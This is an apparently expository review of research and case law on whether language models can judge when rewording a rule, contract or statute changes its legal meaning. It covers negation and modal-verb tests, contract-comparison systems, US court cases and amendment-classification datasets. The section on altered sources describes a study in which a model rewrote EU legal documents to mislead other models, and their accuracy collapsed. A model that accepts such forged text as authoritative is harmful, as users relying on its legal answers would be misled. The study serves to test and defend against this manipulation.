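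Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside several open models and found a likely reason. The negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and boosts a favourite alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". But the models do not use the original answer to work out what to exclude, so they can still answer "Madrid" when it is strongly supported. Training aimed at this weakness raised the share of changed answers in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on the other five.

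These rates probably overstate the danger for rules. A model may treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a slip because the question is strange, but readers expect a "not" in a prohibition.

The team's check of its questions bears more directly on edited rules, because inserting "never" is itself an edit. The check tested whether each insertion negated the whole question and changed nothing else, a property the researchers call negation scope fidelity. GPT-5.6 Luna judged 126,756 pairs and failed 16.9% of them on this point. About 84% of the failures involved "never", mainly because the judge took the word to add a reference to time. For example, a city that is not the capital of India today may once have been.

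Three of the researchers then rated 240 pairs themselves. Like the model, they judged scope and whether each question was grammatical and unambiguous. All three agreed on scope for only 77% of pairs, and for 71% of those with "never", but they agreed on grammar for over 99% of pairs, so scope was the harder judgment. Their majority verdict on scope matched the model's for 84.6% of pairs. Over all three judgments together, Cohen's kappa between the raters and the model was 0.334, which is low partly because nearly every pair passed, making agreement by chance likely.

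The same doubt applies to rules. In "Staff must never share customer data", "never" could extend the ban to the data of people who closed their accounts years ago, or it could be a more emphatic "not".

Models' scores on negation scope also depend on the answer format. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-4B which words a negation applied to. It was right for 76% of sentences when it had to copy out the words, but for 33% when it had to name just the last one.

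Drafters often replace "not lawful" with "unlawful", which should not change a rule's meaning. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested a similar swap in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They asked 29 models whether one statement about probability followed from another. The questions were worded either as "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" or with "not correct" and "not valid" instead. Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and only four models, all small, did better with "not".

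The models scored 33.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were mostly answering the opposite question. The wording may partly explain this. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" is a common way of inviting agreement, and Sonnet's share of yes answers rose from 24% to 85%. The researchers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may also have contributed. The result is little evidence that models confuse "unlawful" with "not lawful" in a statute, but it is a good reason to keep "not" out of the question when asking a model to compare two versions.

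Most of the 29 models also tended to favour one answer, yes or no, whatever the question. To measure this, Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions where yes was right and questions where no was right, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models scored above 0.5.

This kind of bias toward one answer can look like a failure to notice negation. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models endorsed acts such as robbing a store 29% of the time when the prompt stated that someone should do them. When the prompt stated that someone should NOT do them, the models disagreed 80% of the time, which the paper counts as endorsing the act. The paper concludes that the models overlooked the "NOT". But a model that disagreed with most statements of either kind would produce similar figures. Tests of entailment between versions of a rule therefore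 need many pairs for each possible correct answer.

### "Must" and "should"

Modal verbs carry most of a rule's deontic force, meaning how strongly it binds. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) tested whether models judge this force from a sentence's meaning or from the presence of a modal verb. The test used 445 everyday sentences that express a duty, such as a father of two updating his children's emergency contacts at school, and 445 that don't. Models saw each sentence with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and had to decide whether it expressed an obligation.

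GPT-4o detected an obligation in 2% of the everyday sentences when they had no modal verb and in 98% when they had one. The negated forms, such as "must not", had the same effect. The verbs also affected people's ratings, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of the everyday sentences rose from 1.90 without a modal verb to 3.33 with one, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

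The figures overstate the error somewhat. Many linguists would call "You should carry an umbrella" deontic, and "must" in a rulebook normally creates a duty. When asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o found almost no obligations among the everyday sentences, with or without the verbs.

More troubling for rules, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of real duties that lacked a modal verb, although people gave such sentences an average of 3.11 out of 5. Leases and contracts often state duties this way, as in "The tenant pays the rent on the first of the month." A model that relies on the verb could treat a switch to "must pay" as creating a new duty, when only the style has changed. The models also made little distinction between strong and weak verbs. On average, they found obligations in 86% of the everyday sentences with "must" and 79% of those with "should", so they may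 miss the change when a safety policy moves from "must not" to "should avoid".

Park and colleagues propose putting two positive and two negative examples in the prompt, with reasons, and asking the model to reason too. On everyday sentences, this cut the average share of false obligations from 88% to 28%, while the models still recognised 95% of the real duties. All of these sentences contained a modal verb, so the experiment does not show whether the remedy helps models spot duties stated without one.

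The bias may also weaken when a model has to do more than classify a sentence. Park and colleagues gave models 110 scenarios in which someone could not fulfil an obligation and asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding the verbs made no consistent difference to the answers.

### Entailment in contracts

Lawyers who compare contracts need all of these words handled at once. Koreeda and Manning (2021) built the first large dataset for the task, *ContractNLI*. They collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and wrote 17 statements to test against each one, such as "Receiving Party may share some Confidential Information with some third-parties". For every pair, a program had to decide whether the contract entailed the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it, and identify the relevant passages.

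Their main model, built on BERT, reached an accuracy of 0.875, but its F1 for contradictions was only 0.36. It had particular trouble with exceptions. For example, a clause that forbids disclosure to "any person or entity, except its employees" first bans sharing with employees and then allows it. For the statements where such reversals occur, Koreeda and Manning computed a balanced accuracy, so that the model could not do well by always choosing the more common answer. This score fell from 0.84 to 0.66 when the exception was in the same passage as the ban, and from 0.85 to 0.45 when it was elsewhere, sometimes pages away. Exceptions located away from the ban occurred in 44% of the contracts.

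*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, later turned the dataset into questions about short excerpts, which models can answer without searching the whole contract. It also merged "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into a single answer, "unsupported", so the test no longer distinguishes a contract that bans sharing from one that doesn't mention it.

ContractNLI tests one direction only, from contract to statement. In *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison*, Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi (2024) describe a system at the bank JPMorgan Chase that works in both. It compares signed supplier contracts with the bank's standard template, in five steps:

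1. Software converts the scanned contract to text, and GPT-4 writes any later amendments into it.
2. GPT-4 splits each template clause into short statements, called concepts.
3. For each concept, the system retrieves the most relevant parts of the contract, along with any sections they refer to, and asks GPT-4 whether the contract covers the concept.
4. In the reverse direction, GPT-4 lists anything in the contract clause that the template concepts lack.
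5. The deviations go into a library, sorted by how often they occur, which lawyers can use to revise the template.

On 25 of the bank's contracts, staff judged that GPT-4 had correctly classified 96.46% of the concepts as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The staff were used to legal documents but were not trained lawyers. The paper does not give a separate figure for contradictions, which are usually rare and matter most.

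The results were less impressive on the public test, ContractNLI, where GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.70 for contradictions. Narendra and colleagues compare this F1 with the 0.36 to 0.39 that BERT models had scored, but they left out the "not mentioned" cases, which makes the task easier. When Koreeda and Manning also left out those cases, their model had an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.49 for contradictions. So GPT-4 was better at finding contradictions, though by less than the first comparison suggests, and it was no more accurate overall. Both papers' models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

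Other weaknesses lie in the design, so a better model would not remove them. Splitting a clause can separate a duty from its condition. In the paper's example, a template clause requires suppliers to have procedures against identity theft *whenever* they hold certain consumer data. One of the resulting concepts requires the procedures unconditionally, and the condition becomes a separate concept, that the work "may include" such data. A contract that copied the template word for word would not, strictly, entail the unconditional duty. The customer-data clause would have the same problem if "Staff must not share customer data with third parties" became one concept and the exception another.

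The questions to the model are also looser than entailment. A contract can "cover" a concept by contradicting it, and "additional information" may be a new duty, which tightens the contract, or a new exception, which loosens it. Telling which still requires checking whether someone could comply with one text and break the other.

### Texts with more than one reading

The most serious objection to all this work is that a label such as "entailed" assumes each text has one settled meaning, and many texts do not. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* notes that semanticists still argue about how "only" behaves in entailments and what "many" means. In ContractNLI, the final labels came largely from one researcher in computational linguistics, who reviewed the work of two crowdworkers on some contracts and labelled others alone.

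Some answers scored as model errors are disagreements about how to read a sentence. Ozeki and colleagues found that most models did poorly at inferring "may" from "must". In one of their examples, the expected answer is that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health." GPT-4o rejected this inference on the ground that a duty leaves no choice, and many people would agree.

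Collecting more opinions helps only up to a point, because the labels record what people commonly infer, including their common mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the usual practice "entailment by democracy" for this reason. Formal logic doesn't avoid the problem either. A solver can test whether each version follows from the other once someone has translated both into code, but the translator has to choose a reading first. Translation is also hard in practice. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models could turn statutes and case facts into programs or reason in plain language, and the best scores on the hard questions were 44.4% for tax calculations and 46.6 (macro-F1) for housing law.

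The best reply is that comparing two versions demands less than interpreting either one. Take the dispute over whether an email counts as "writing". Moving the exception to the front of the clause is harmless if emails count and equally harmless if they do not, so a reviewer need not settle the dispute. The test then becomes:

C*ᵢ*(*r*) = C*ᵢ*(*r′*) for every plausible reading *i*

where each reading interprets shared words the same way in both versions, and the same must hold for the violations. If the two versions match on every reading, the edit is harmless. If they differ on every reading, it is a change. If they match on some readings only, the honest label is "disputed", together with a case that brings out the difference.

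The reply fails when an edit replaces the words in dispute. Suppose an edit replaces "third parties" with "outside companies", and an employee sends data to a subsidiary of the firm. One lawyer may think the subsidiary is a third party but not an outside company, while another may think it is neither. A model can find this case and set out both readings, but it has no authority to choose between them. For a statute or a contract, a court usually has that authority.

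## Legal effect: when rewording changes the law and when it does not

A rule's words only partly determine what the law requires, because courts can choose between readings. The law's requirements also depend on definitions elsewhere in the statute, past rulings, and the conventions judges follow in interpreting it. Two versions of a rule can therefore have different effects even if their wording is identical, and a rule can be reworded without changing its effect.

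Maine's employment law has an example of the first. Its overtime rule protects any "employee" but takes the definition of that word from another section. Until 1965, the definition left out people who worked in distributing fish and other aquatic products. The legislature then deleted the reference to distributing, as the federal appeals judge Barron recounted in *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017). That brought these workers within the definition without changing the wording of the overtime rule, though whether they earned overtime also depended on the rule's exemptions. Similarly, a company could extend the customer-data clause to people who have closed their accounts just by redefining "customer".

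Legislatures can also declare that new wording does not change the law. In a 1983 act quoted in the U.S. Code (2008), Congress replaced a set of older laws and said that the new sections restate them "without substantive change". A judge who notices a difference in wording then has a strong reason to disregard it.

### Restyling the federal court rules

American federal courts have rewritten whole rulebooks without intending to change their legal effect. New versions of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits, took effect in December 2007, and new Federal Rules of Evidence followed in December 2011. The committees of judges, lawyers and professors that drafted them reworded almost every rule and described the changes in the official notes as "intended to be stylistic only".

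The evidence committee explained in its note to Rule 101 how it told style from substance. It rejected any edit that could change a ruling on admissibility under the existing practice of any circuit (the federal appeals courts are divided into circuits, which sometimes disagree). It also rejected edits that would change the procedure for ruling on evidence, or reorganise a rule so much that lawyers would have to argue about it differently. It left "sacred phrases" such as "truth of the matter asserted" alone because lawyers know them so well. Replacing one with a synonym might confuse lawyers even if it changed no verdicts.

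Critics, among them the law professor Edward Hartnett in *Against (Mere) Restyling* (2006), thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Lawyers will use any argument that helps a client, so they may claim that any altered word changed the rule. Decades of decisions quote the old text, and everyone who relies on them now has to check that they still apply. The assurance that the changes are only stylistic appears in a note, and a judge who puts the text first may discount it. A committee also cannot foresee every case in which the new wording will be applied.

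The drafters, including their consultant Joseph Kimble, replied that the old text was also risky. It used different words for the same idea, which tempted readers to look for differences nobody had intended. It also relied on "shall", which can mean "must", "should" or "may". The drafters published their proposals for comment, tried to preserve ambiguities they could not resolve without taking sides, and used a separate process for improvements that would change a result.

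Rule 56 shows how hard this was. It covers summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The old text said judgment "shall be rendered" in such cases, and the restylers changed "shall" to "should". In 2010 the committee restored "shall", explaining that neither "must" nor "should" suited the case law on whether judges have discretion to refuse. Courts had already recognised some discretion, so "should" need not have changed any outcome. But "shall" had allowed more than one view of how much discretion judges had, and the drafters found no modern word that did the same.

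Reissuing the federal civil rules in 2007 also risked changing which laws took priority, even where a rule's meaning stayed the same. Under the statute that authorises the federal rules, a new rule overrides earlier laws that conflict with it. A reissued rule could therefore have overridden a statute that Congress had passed since the original rule took effect. The drafters prevented this by adding a sentence to Rule 86 that keeps the old order of priority.

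### Conflicting presumptions about new wording

The restylers could also rely on a presumption that courts apply to wholesale revisions. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Finley v. United States* (1989) arose after a plane hit power lines near San Diego, killing a woman's husband and two of her children. She sued the federal government in federal court over the airport's runway lights and air traffic control, then sought to add the city and the power company as defendants, although she had no separate basis for suing them there.

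Before 1948, the relevant statute gave federal courts power over "any claim against the United States". Congress then revised the whole code on courts, changing the phrase to "civil actions on claims against the United States". She argued from the new wording that a civil action can include other defendants as long as one of the claims is against the government.

The Court disagreed, by five votes to four. When Congress revises and consolidates the laws, judges do not infer a change of effect "unless such intention is clearly expressed". The Court also attributed the edit to a change in terminology. The Federal Rules had recently made "civil action" the standard name for a lawsuit, and the revisers had inserted it throughout the provisions on the district courts' jurisdiction. In 1990, Congress passed a new statute that generally allows claims like hers.

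Under an opposing canon, or rule of thumb for interpretation, "different words usually signal different meanings", in the words of Midpage's case summary of *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Lawyers apply it both to variations within a statute and to amendments, on the theory that a legislature doesn't change a sentence for no reason.

Both canons give way when the context clearly points to another meaning (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Roughly speaking, courts presume no change when Congress tidies up an entire code, and presume a change when it amends one provision. The same edit can therefore leave the law unchanged in one bill and change it in another. A model that receives only the two texts isn't told which kind of bill made the edit.

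### The missing comma in Oakhurst Dairy

Maine's overtime rule exempts certain work with food. In 2017, the list of exempt activities read "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution". Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy distributed perishable food but did not pack it. They claimed overtime, arguing that the last item covered only packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. The dairy argued that distribution was a separate exempt activity.

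Both sides had reasonable arguments. The dairy argued that the drivers' reading left the list with no "or" before its last item. It also argued that "shipment" and "distribution" are synonyms, so the second word would be redundant if both described packing. The drivers answered that shipment means using an outside carrier, while distribution means using the seller's own vehicles. They also noted that "distribution" lacked the "-ing" ending of the listed activities and instead had the same grammatical form as "shipment". Under Maine's drafting manual, drafters should omit the comma before the last item in a list but take care when an item has a modifier.

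Barron also compared the exemption with a related Maine provision from 1961, which had covered packing "for shipment" and work "in" distributing. The legislature had since dropped the second "in" and replaced "distributing" with "distribution". Barron reasoned that if the legislature had wanted to keep distribution as a separate activity, it would have had no reason to make edits that only created doubt. This argument applies the canon that new words signal a new meaning. Barron still found the evidence inconclusive, and the drivers won because Maine courts read unclear wage laws in favour of workers.

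Barron thought the drivers would clearly have been exempt from overtime if the legislature had added the comma before the lawsuit. That edit would have changed the law if the rule includes the principle, which already existed, that doubtful wage laws favour workers. In that case the drivers were already entitled to overtime, and the comma would have taken it away. Without that principle, the edit looks like a clarification, since the old text left the drivers' case in doubt. A state trial court had read the exemption the dairy's way in 2002, and Maine's highest court had decided the appeal on other grounds.

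The second analysis follows the definition by cases more strictly, but it leaves little room for clarification. Courts have to decide every dispute, so if every fallback principle counts as part of the rule, hardly any case is open and hardly any edit merely clarifies. It seems more useful to ask whether a competent reader could have predicted the verdict. Two lower-court judges in the lawsuit had sided with the dairy, which suggests the outcome of the appeal was hard to predict, so "clarifying" is the better label for a comma added before it. The same comma added after the appeal would have reversed a decided case.

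The legislature changed the list's wording as well as its punctuation. The Maine Legislature's *Public Law, Chapter 387, LD 1828* shows that by 2019 the list read "canning; processing; preserving; freezing; drying; marketing; storing; packing for shipment; or distributing". Drivers who distribute food are now clearly exempt, which reverses the outcome of the appeal for future work. But the new text mentions packing only "for shipment". Under the drivers' definitions, someone who packs milk for the dairy's own trucks was exempt under the old text and may not be under the new one. The dairy could argue that such packing is part of distributing. A reviewer who looked only at the dispute that prompted the amendment would probably miss this question.

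### "And" in Pulsifer

The word in dispute in *Pulsifer v. United States* was "and". A federal law lets some drug offenders escape a mandatory minimum sentence if, among other things, the defendant "does not have":

- (A) more than four criminal history points,
- (B) an earlier offence worth three points, and
- (C) an earlier violent offence worth two points.

Mark Pulsifer, who faced at least 15 years in prison, had two earlier three-point offences, according to Midpage. He therefore met conditions A and B but not C. He argued that only someone who meets all three conditions loses the chance of a lower sentence. The government argued that meeting any one is enough.

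Appeals courts had split. The Ninth Circuit read "and" as Pulsifer did, while the Eighth and Seventh sided with the government, as Law&Crime reported. In March 2024 the Supreme Court agreed with the government by six votes to three, holding that a defendant must satisfy each of the conditions (SCOTUSblog, *Pulsifer v. United States*, 2024). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, reasoned in part that Pulsifer's reading would make one of the requirements redundant, a point that Roll Call's *Supreme Court limits who qualifies for safety valve sentencing law* (2024) highlighted. A three-point offence and a two-point offence add up to five points, so anyone with B and C would already have A.

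According to Law360's *Context Is Everything In Justices' Sentencing Relief Decision*, the Court thought "and" here "cannot be construed in the abstract" and had to be read with the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The Guidelines determine how many points an offence is worth, so revising them can change who qualifies even if the statute stays the same. Gorsuch's dissent in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) began with the history of the statute, which Congress passed after long mandatory sentences had helped to fill federal prisons.

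The rewrites "does not have any of the following" and "does not have all of the following" are both clearer than the original. The table classifies each by its effect on a defendant like Pulsifer.

| Rewrite | Ninth Circuit, before the ruling | Eighth Circuit, before the ruling | A circuit that had not decided | Everywhere, after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "any of the following" | Changes the rule | Preserves it | Clarifies it | Preserves it |
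| "all of the following" | Preserves it | Changes the rule | Clarifies it | Changes the rule |

The two texts are the same in every column, so filling in the table requires knowledge of what the courts had decided, where and when, as well as skill in reading English.

### How steadily models read legal wording

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal term. One judge, Kevin Newsom, has put such questions to chatbots, including whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers deserve any weight, using 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages a satellite navigation unit.

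The researchers phrased the question about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or offered lettered options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was covered, or with a statement that the customer was not. The right answer might change from "yes" to "no" between versions, but the verdict on coverage should have stayed the same.

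Models rarely reached the same verdict under all nine phrasings. Across 15 models and 138 disputes, this happened in only nine of 2,070 combinations. When asked in the simplest way, three small models each gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes. GPT-4 was much steadier than the total suggests, since it gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 disputes. The phrasings most likely to produce a different verdict from the rest contained "disagree" or a negation. "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance?" would confuse many people too, but the people in the comparison answered only a straightforward question.

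About 30 people judged each dispute. GPT-4's answers to the simplest phrasing predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, with a cut-off the researchers chose to best fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one of the disputes it mispredicted, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, which leaked through a crack. The policy covered damage from a sudden flow of *water*. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

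Except for GPT-4, Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial training on text, because Newsom had argued that models learn how people use words from vast amounts of text. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about newer models. They report a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason, was fairly robust to phrasing but still did not match human judgments well.

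Other models have given different answers to the same prompt. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. A model condensed each appeal into three paragraphs of facts and a paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers asked three models which side should win, 20 times per case, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, was inconsistent on 14 of its 50 cases, but its randomness setting could not be lowered.

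A question counted as unstable even if 19 of the 20 answers agreed, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to that. The questions were also hard by design, so some instability is expected. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found none of the reasoning unsound. The conflicting answers gave the arguments different weight, for example over whether a limit on advertising was "no more extensive than is necessary". Which questions were difficult also varied by model, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.18 between the models' stability scores.

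### Text and purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, based on five experiments on 13 models. The basic design separates a rule's text from its purpose. In one rule, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions. A customer with an unruly dog violates both text and purpose, and a blind customer with a calm guide dog violates only the text. Someone with a naughty monkey violates only the purpose, and a customer with no animal violates neither. Three other rules, including "no vehicles in the park", had the same four kinds of case.

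In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each story had broken the rule. Some saw published stories, and others saw new ones written after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not rely on memorized answers. Both the rule's text and its purpose affected every model's ratings, as they did people's.

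The new stories also happened to test rewording. "No Dogs Permitted" became "Dogs are forbidden", and the researchers expected the two sets to work identically. But violating the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 in the new ones, and all four models shifted in the same direction. The new set also changed the characters and details, so the rule's wording may not have caused the shift. Still, both people and models responded differently to versions that experts had meant to be equivalent.

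A second experiment used newer, cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. It varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated strongly with people's (median about 0.91, lowest 0.775). In the last experiment, asking for more reasoning made little difference to most models, including GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings depended somewhat less on the text as it reasoned more.

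These results are compatible with the reports of instability, even though both tested GPT-4o. Nunes and colleagues compared averages over many runs, which smooth out random reversals. Their cases also differ in obvious ways, such as whether there is a dog, whereas the appeals were close enough to divide panels of judges. A model can identify which kinds of fact matter under a rule and still answer inconsistently in close cases.

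Difficulty alone doesn't make every model answer inconsistently. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a car-accident case from an earlier experiment with judges and asked whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages. Changing the accident's location always switched GPT-5's answer, and a detail meant to arouse sympathy never did, whether the court used a fixed rule or a flexible standard. Changing the location moved the judges' decisions by 48 percentage points under the rule and 9 under the standard. Neither shift was statistically significant, which suggests that there were few judges. Because GPT-5 was tested on a single case, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle others.

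Giving weight to a rule's purpose also makes edits harder to judge. If the restaurant changes "no dogs" to "no animals", the text clearly bans more than it did. But someone who already thinks a noisy monkey goes against the purpose of the old rule may find its owner at fault under both versions and see no difference. A well-behaved cat would show the change more clearly, because it breaks the text of the new rule but doesn't break the text of the old one or go against the purpose of either.

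### When the source itself is altered

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which legal texts to trust. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU legal acts, for instance where one repeals the other or extends its validity. Each model answered without any documents, then with the real ones, and then with altered copies. A language model altered the copies to lead the reader to a wrong answer, changing things like dates, exceptions or the relationship between two provisions. The instructions allowed the tested models to disregard documents that seemed misleading.

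Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% without documents, 97.5% with the real ones and 14.0% with the altered ones. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4% under the same conditions. The small Llama 3.1 8B fell less, from 68.0% with real documents to 31.8% with altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on official-looking text, and that larger models are more easily misled. They also regard law as especially vulnerable, but when the documents were altered, four of the seven models scored lower on the medical comparison questions than on the legal ones.

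The low scores are partly good news for someone checking edits. A model that changes its answer when a date or an exception changes is responding to the text, as it must to apply an amended rule. The experiment counts the changed answer as an error because the altered text was not the law. But a forged amendment can look exactly like a real one, so a model needs information beyond the text to determine which version is in force.

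### Can an unsteady reader compare two versions?

It is tempting to conclude that a model with unstable verdicts on one version of a rule can't be trusted to compare two. Whether that follows depends on how the comparison works. Suppose software asks for a verdict under the old text, asks again under the new text, and reports a change if the verdicts differ. If the model favours one side with probability *p* on each run, two independent runs on an *unchanged* text will disagree with probability:

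2*p*(1 − *p*)

If 14 of 20 answers to a question favour one side, *p* is about 0.7, and the software would raise a false alarm 42% of the time. Taking the majority of 21 runs for each version would cut this to about 5%, but it requires many more runs and can't correct a model that answers "covered" to every question and so misses every change.

The conclusion is much weaker when the model sees both texts together. Barron's opinion is 29 pages long, mostly about what the Maine exemption meant without a comma, but he needed only a sentence to explain what a comma would do. Likewise, a model might struggle to decide whether a limit on advertising is "no more extensive than is necessary" but still see immediately that replacing "necessary" with "helpful" makes the test easier to pass. None of these experiments asked models to compare two versions, so they don't show how often models can do this.

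Even a perfect comparison of the texts would not always reveal the legal effect. A model can determine from the wording that "any of the following" rules out Pulsifer's reading, but it needs the case law to determine whether anyone loses a right they had before. The model can be given the case law and any official note on the purpose of the edit, but it should probably compare the texts before reading the note. Models that accept altered EU documents as accurate may also accept a note that calls an edit stylistic, and a model that read the 2007 note to Rule 56 first might overlook the change from "shall" to "should".

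## Comparing two versions of a legal text

Researchers have only recently begun to give programs two versions of a legal text and ask whether the difference matters. In *Detecting Relevant Differences Between Similar Legal Texts*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained programs to separate "relevant" differences between investment treaties from "stylistic" ones. They labelled their 12,968 pairs of passages automatically, using a treaty database that files articles under topics, such as environmental protection, according to their keywords. If two very similar passages had the same topics, the difference counted as stylistic. If they shared less than a third of their topics, it counted as relevant. Pairs of passages that were much less similar formed a third class.

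The best program, built on a refined version of BERT called RoBERTa, classified 96% of the test pairs correctly. In 60% of its errors, it labelled a stylistic difference as relevant. In one such pair, states must "encourage" and "accept" foreign investments under one treaty, and "promote" and "admit" them under the other. But the labels record whether the topic changed. A clause on labour standards differs relevantly from a similar clause on the environment, while "shall admit investments" and "may admit investments" would normally count as a stylistic difference, because the topic is the same. The 96% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the program can tell whether an edit changes a rule's meaning.

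### Sorting amendments to EU law

Yu and colleagues used human judgment instead of keywords. For *RegTrack*, they divided 18 consolidated versions of six EU acts into articles, paragraphs and points, and paired each provision with its counterpart in the next version. Annotators then sorted the resulting 4,772 entries into six classes, using the compliance test to separate rewordings from changes of meaning.

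DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025, did best of the four language models in the experiment. Its macro-F1 was 0.92 when it received provisions already matched, and 0.57 when it also had to find the match. The table shows its F1 for each class on the 799 test entries, which come from five of the six acts. The class sizes in the test were calculated from the paper's accuracy fractions.

| Class | All entries | Test entries | F1, match supplied | F1, match not supplied |
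|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,545 | 471 | 0.999 | 0.962 |
| Rewording | 71 | 7 | 0.923 | 0 |
| Reference update | 10 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.364 |
| Change of meaning | 266 | 75 | 0.973 | 0.394 |
| Addition | 677 | 170 | – | 0.907 |
| Deletion | 203 | 72 | – | 0.779 |

The 0.92 is slightly too high because it averages six classes, including perfect scores for additions and deletions, which the task with matched provisions leaves out. The average over the other four classes is 0.87. The printed figure for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, is 0.86 and covers only those four, so the two models performed about equally well.

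Most of the test is also trivial, because annotators used "no change" only for identical text, which ordinary comparison software can detect. The other 86 provisions were altered, and 75 of them changed in meaning. A program that labeled every alteration a change of meaning would score an F1 of 0.93 on the change-of-meaning class. DeepSeek scored only slightly higher, at 0.97, and gpt-oss-120b scored lower, at 0.90.

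DeepSeek's scores imply that it recognised 72 of the 75 changes of meaning. It called none of the other three a rewording, but it classified at least two as reference updates. This is good evidence that the model notices real changes. The evidence about false alarms is much weaker, because the test contains only seven rewordings. DeepSeek recognised six of them, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 97%. Using all six acts would help only to a limited extent, since the whole dataset has 71 rewordings, whereas the amendment did not change the relevant rule in 331 of the 759 items in *NitiBench+*.

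Yu and colleagues print two examples of edits that they expect to defeat simpler software. Both come from the EU's emissions trading directive:

- **A rewording that looks like a change.** The old text refers to "any SMEs covered by the Community scheme". The new text spells out "small and medium-sized enterprises" and calls the scheme the "EU ETS". The firms and the scheme are the same, but a program that counts shared words sees a large difference.
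- **A change that looks like a rewording.** This is the amendment that brought shipping companies into the provision on recognising allowances. It also drops a reference to paragraph 2a, under which aircraft operators' obligations previously fell. The sentence is still so similar that an embedding may hardly move.

The researchers expect language models to do better on both. These are illustrations, not recorded results, because the researchers used the directive's data to tune the simpler methods and did not include it among the five test acts.

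### Finding the provision first

A reviewer comparing two long documents has to find the altered provisions before classifying them. *VersionRAG* gives three reasons this is hard for statutes. Successive versions repeat nearly the same boilerplate. They come without a changelog, so software has to find every amendment by comparing the texts. Most amendments are also tiny edits, such as a redefined term, in very long documents.

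In the harder *RegTrack* task, the model received one provision and all the provisions in the other version. It had to pick the counterpart, or answer that there was none, and then classify the change. An answer counted as correct only if both parts were right. DeepSeek's average over the same four classes fell from 0.87 to 0.43.

Failed matches explain only part of this fall. When DeepSeek only had to match provisions, it found the right counterpart for 54 of the 75 that changed in meaning and for five of the seven rewordings. If it had classified those as well as before, it would have scored far above 0.39 and 0. The prompt may have contributed, because in the combined task it described "no change" as text that is "identical or nearly identical", while the annotators had reserved that label for identical text. A model that followed the prompt would have put many one-word edits in the wrong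 class. The prompt for matched provisions gave no definitions, so it did not create this problem.

The 0.57 is therefore a poor measure of whether models understand amendments. The experiment also had each system both match provisions and classify the changes, whereas a sensible developer would use a language model only for the classification, since ordinary software can match most provisions by article number. Yu and colleagues prepared their own data that way, matching by number first and then by similar text. One small embedding model got 91.9% of the combined answers right, compared with DeepSeek's 87.0%, though it too did badly on changes of meaning, with an F1 of 0.46.

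Matching errors can also hide edits in much larger collections. *DOCKET* used software to align proposed US rules with their final versions. The software classed 80,246 provisions as unchanged, 12,466 as modified, 70,279 as dropped and 71,857 as new. Some of the "dropped" provisions probably reappear among the "new" ones, rewritten too heavily for the software to match them. Later steps cannot classify these edits because they never compare the two versions.

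### Marking the words that changed

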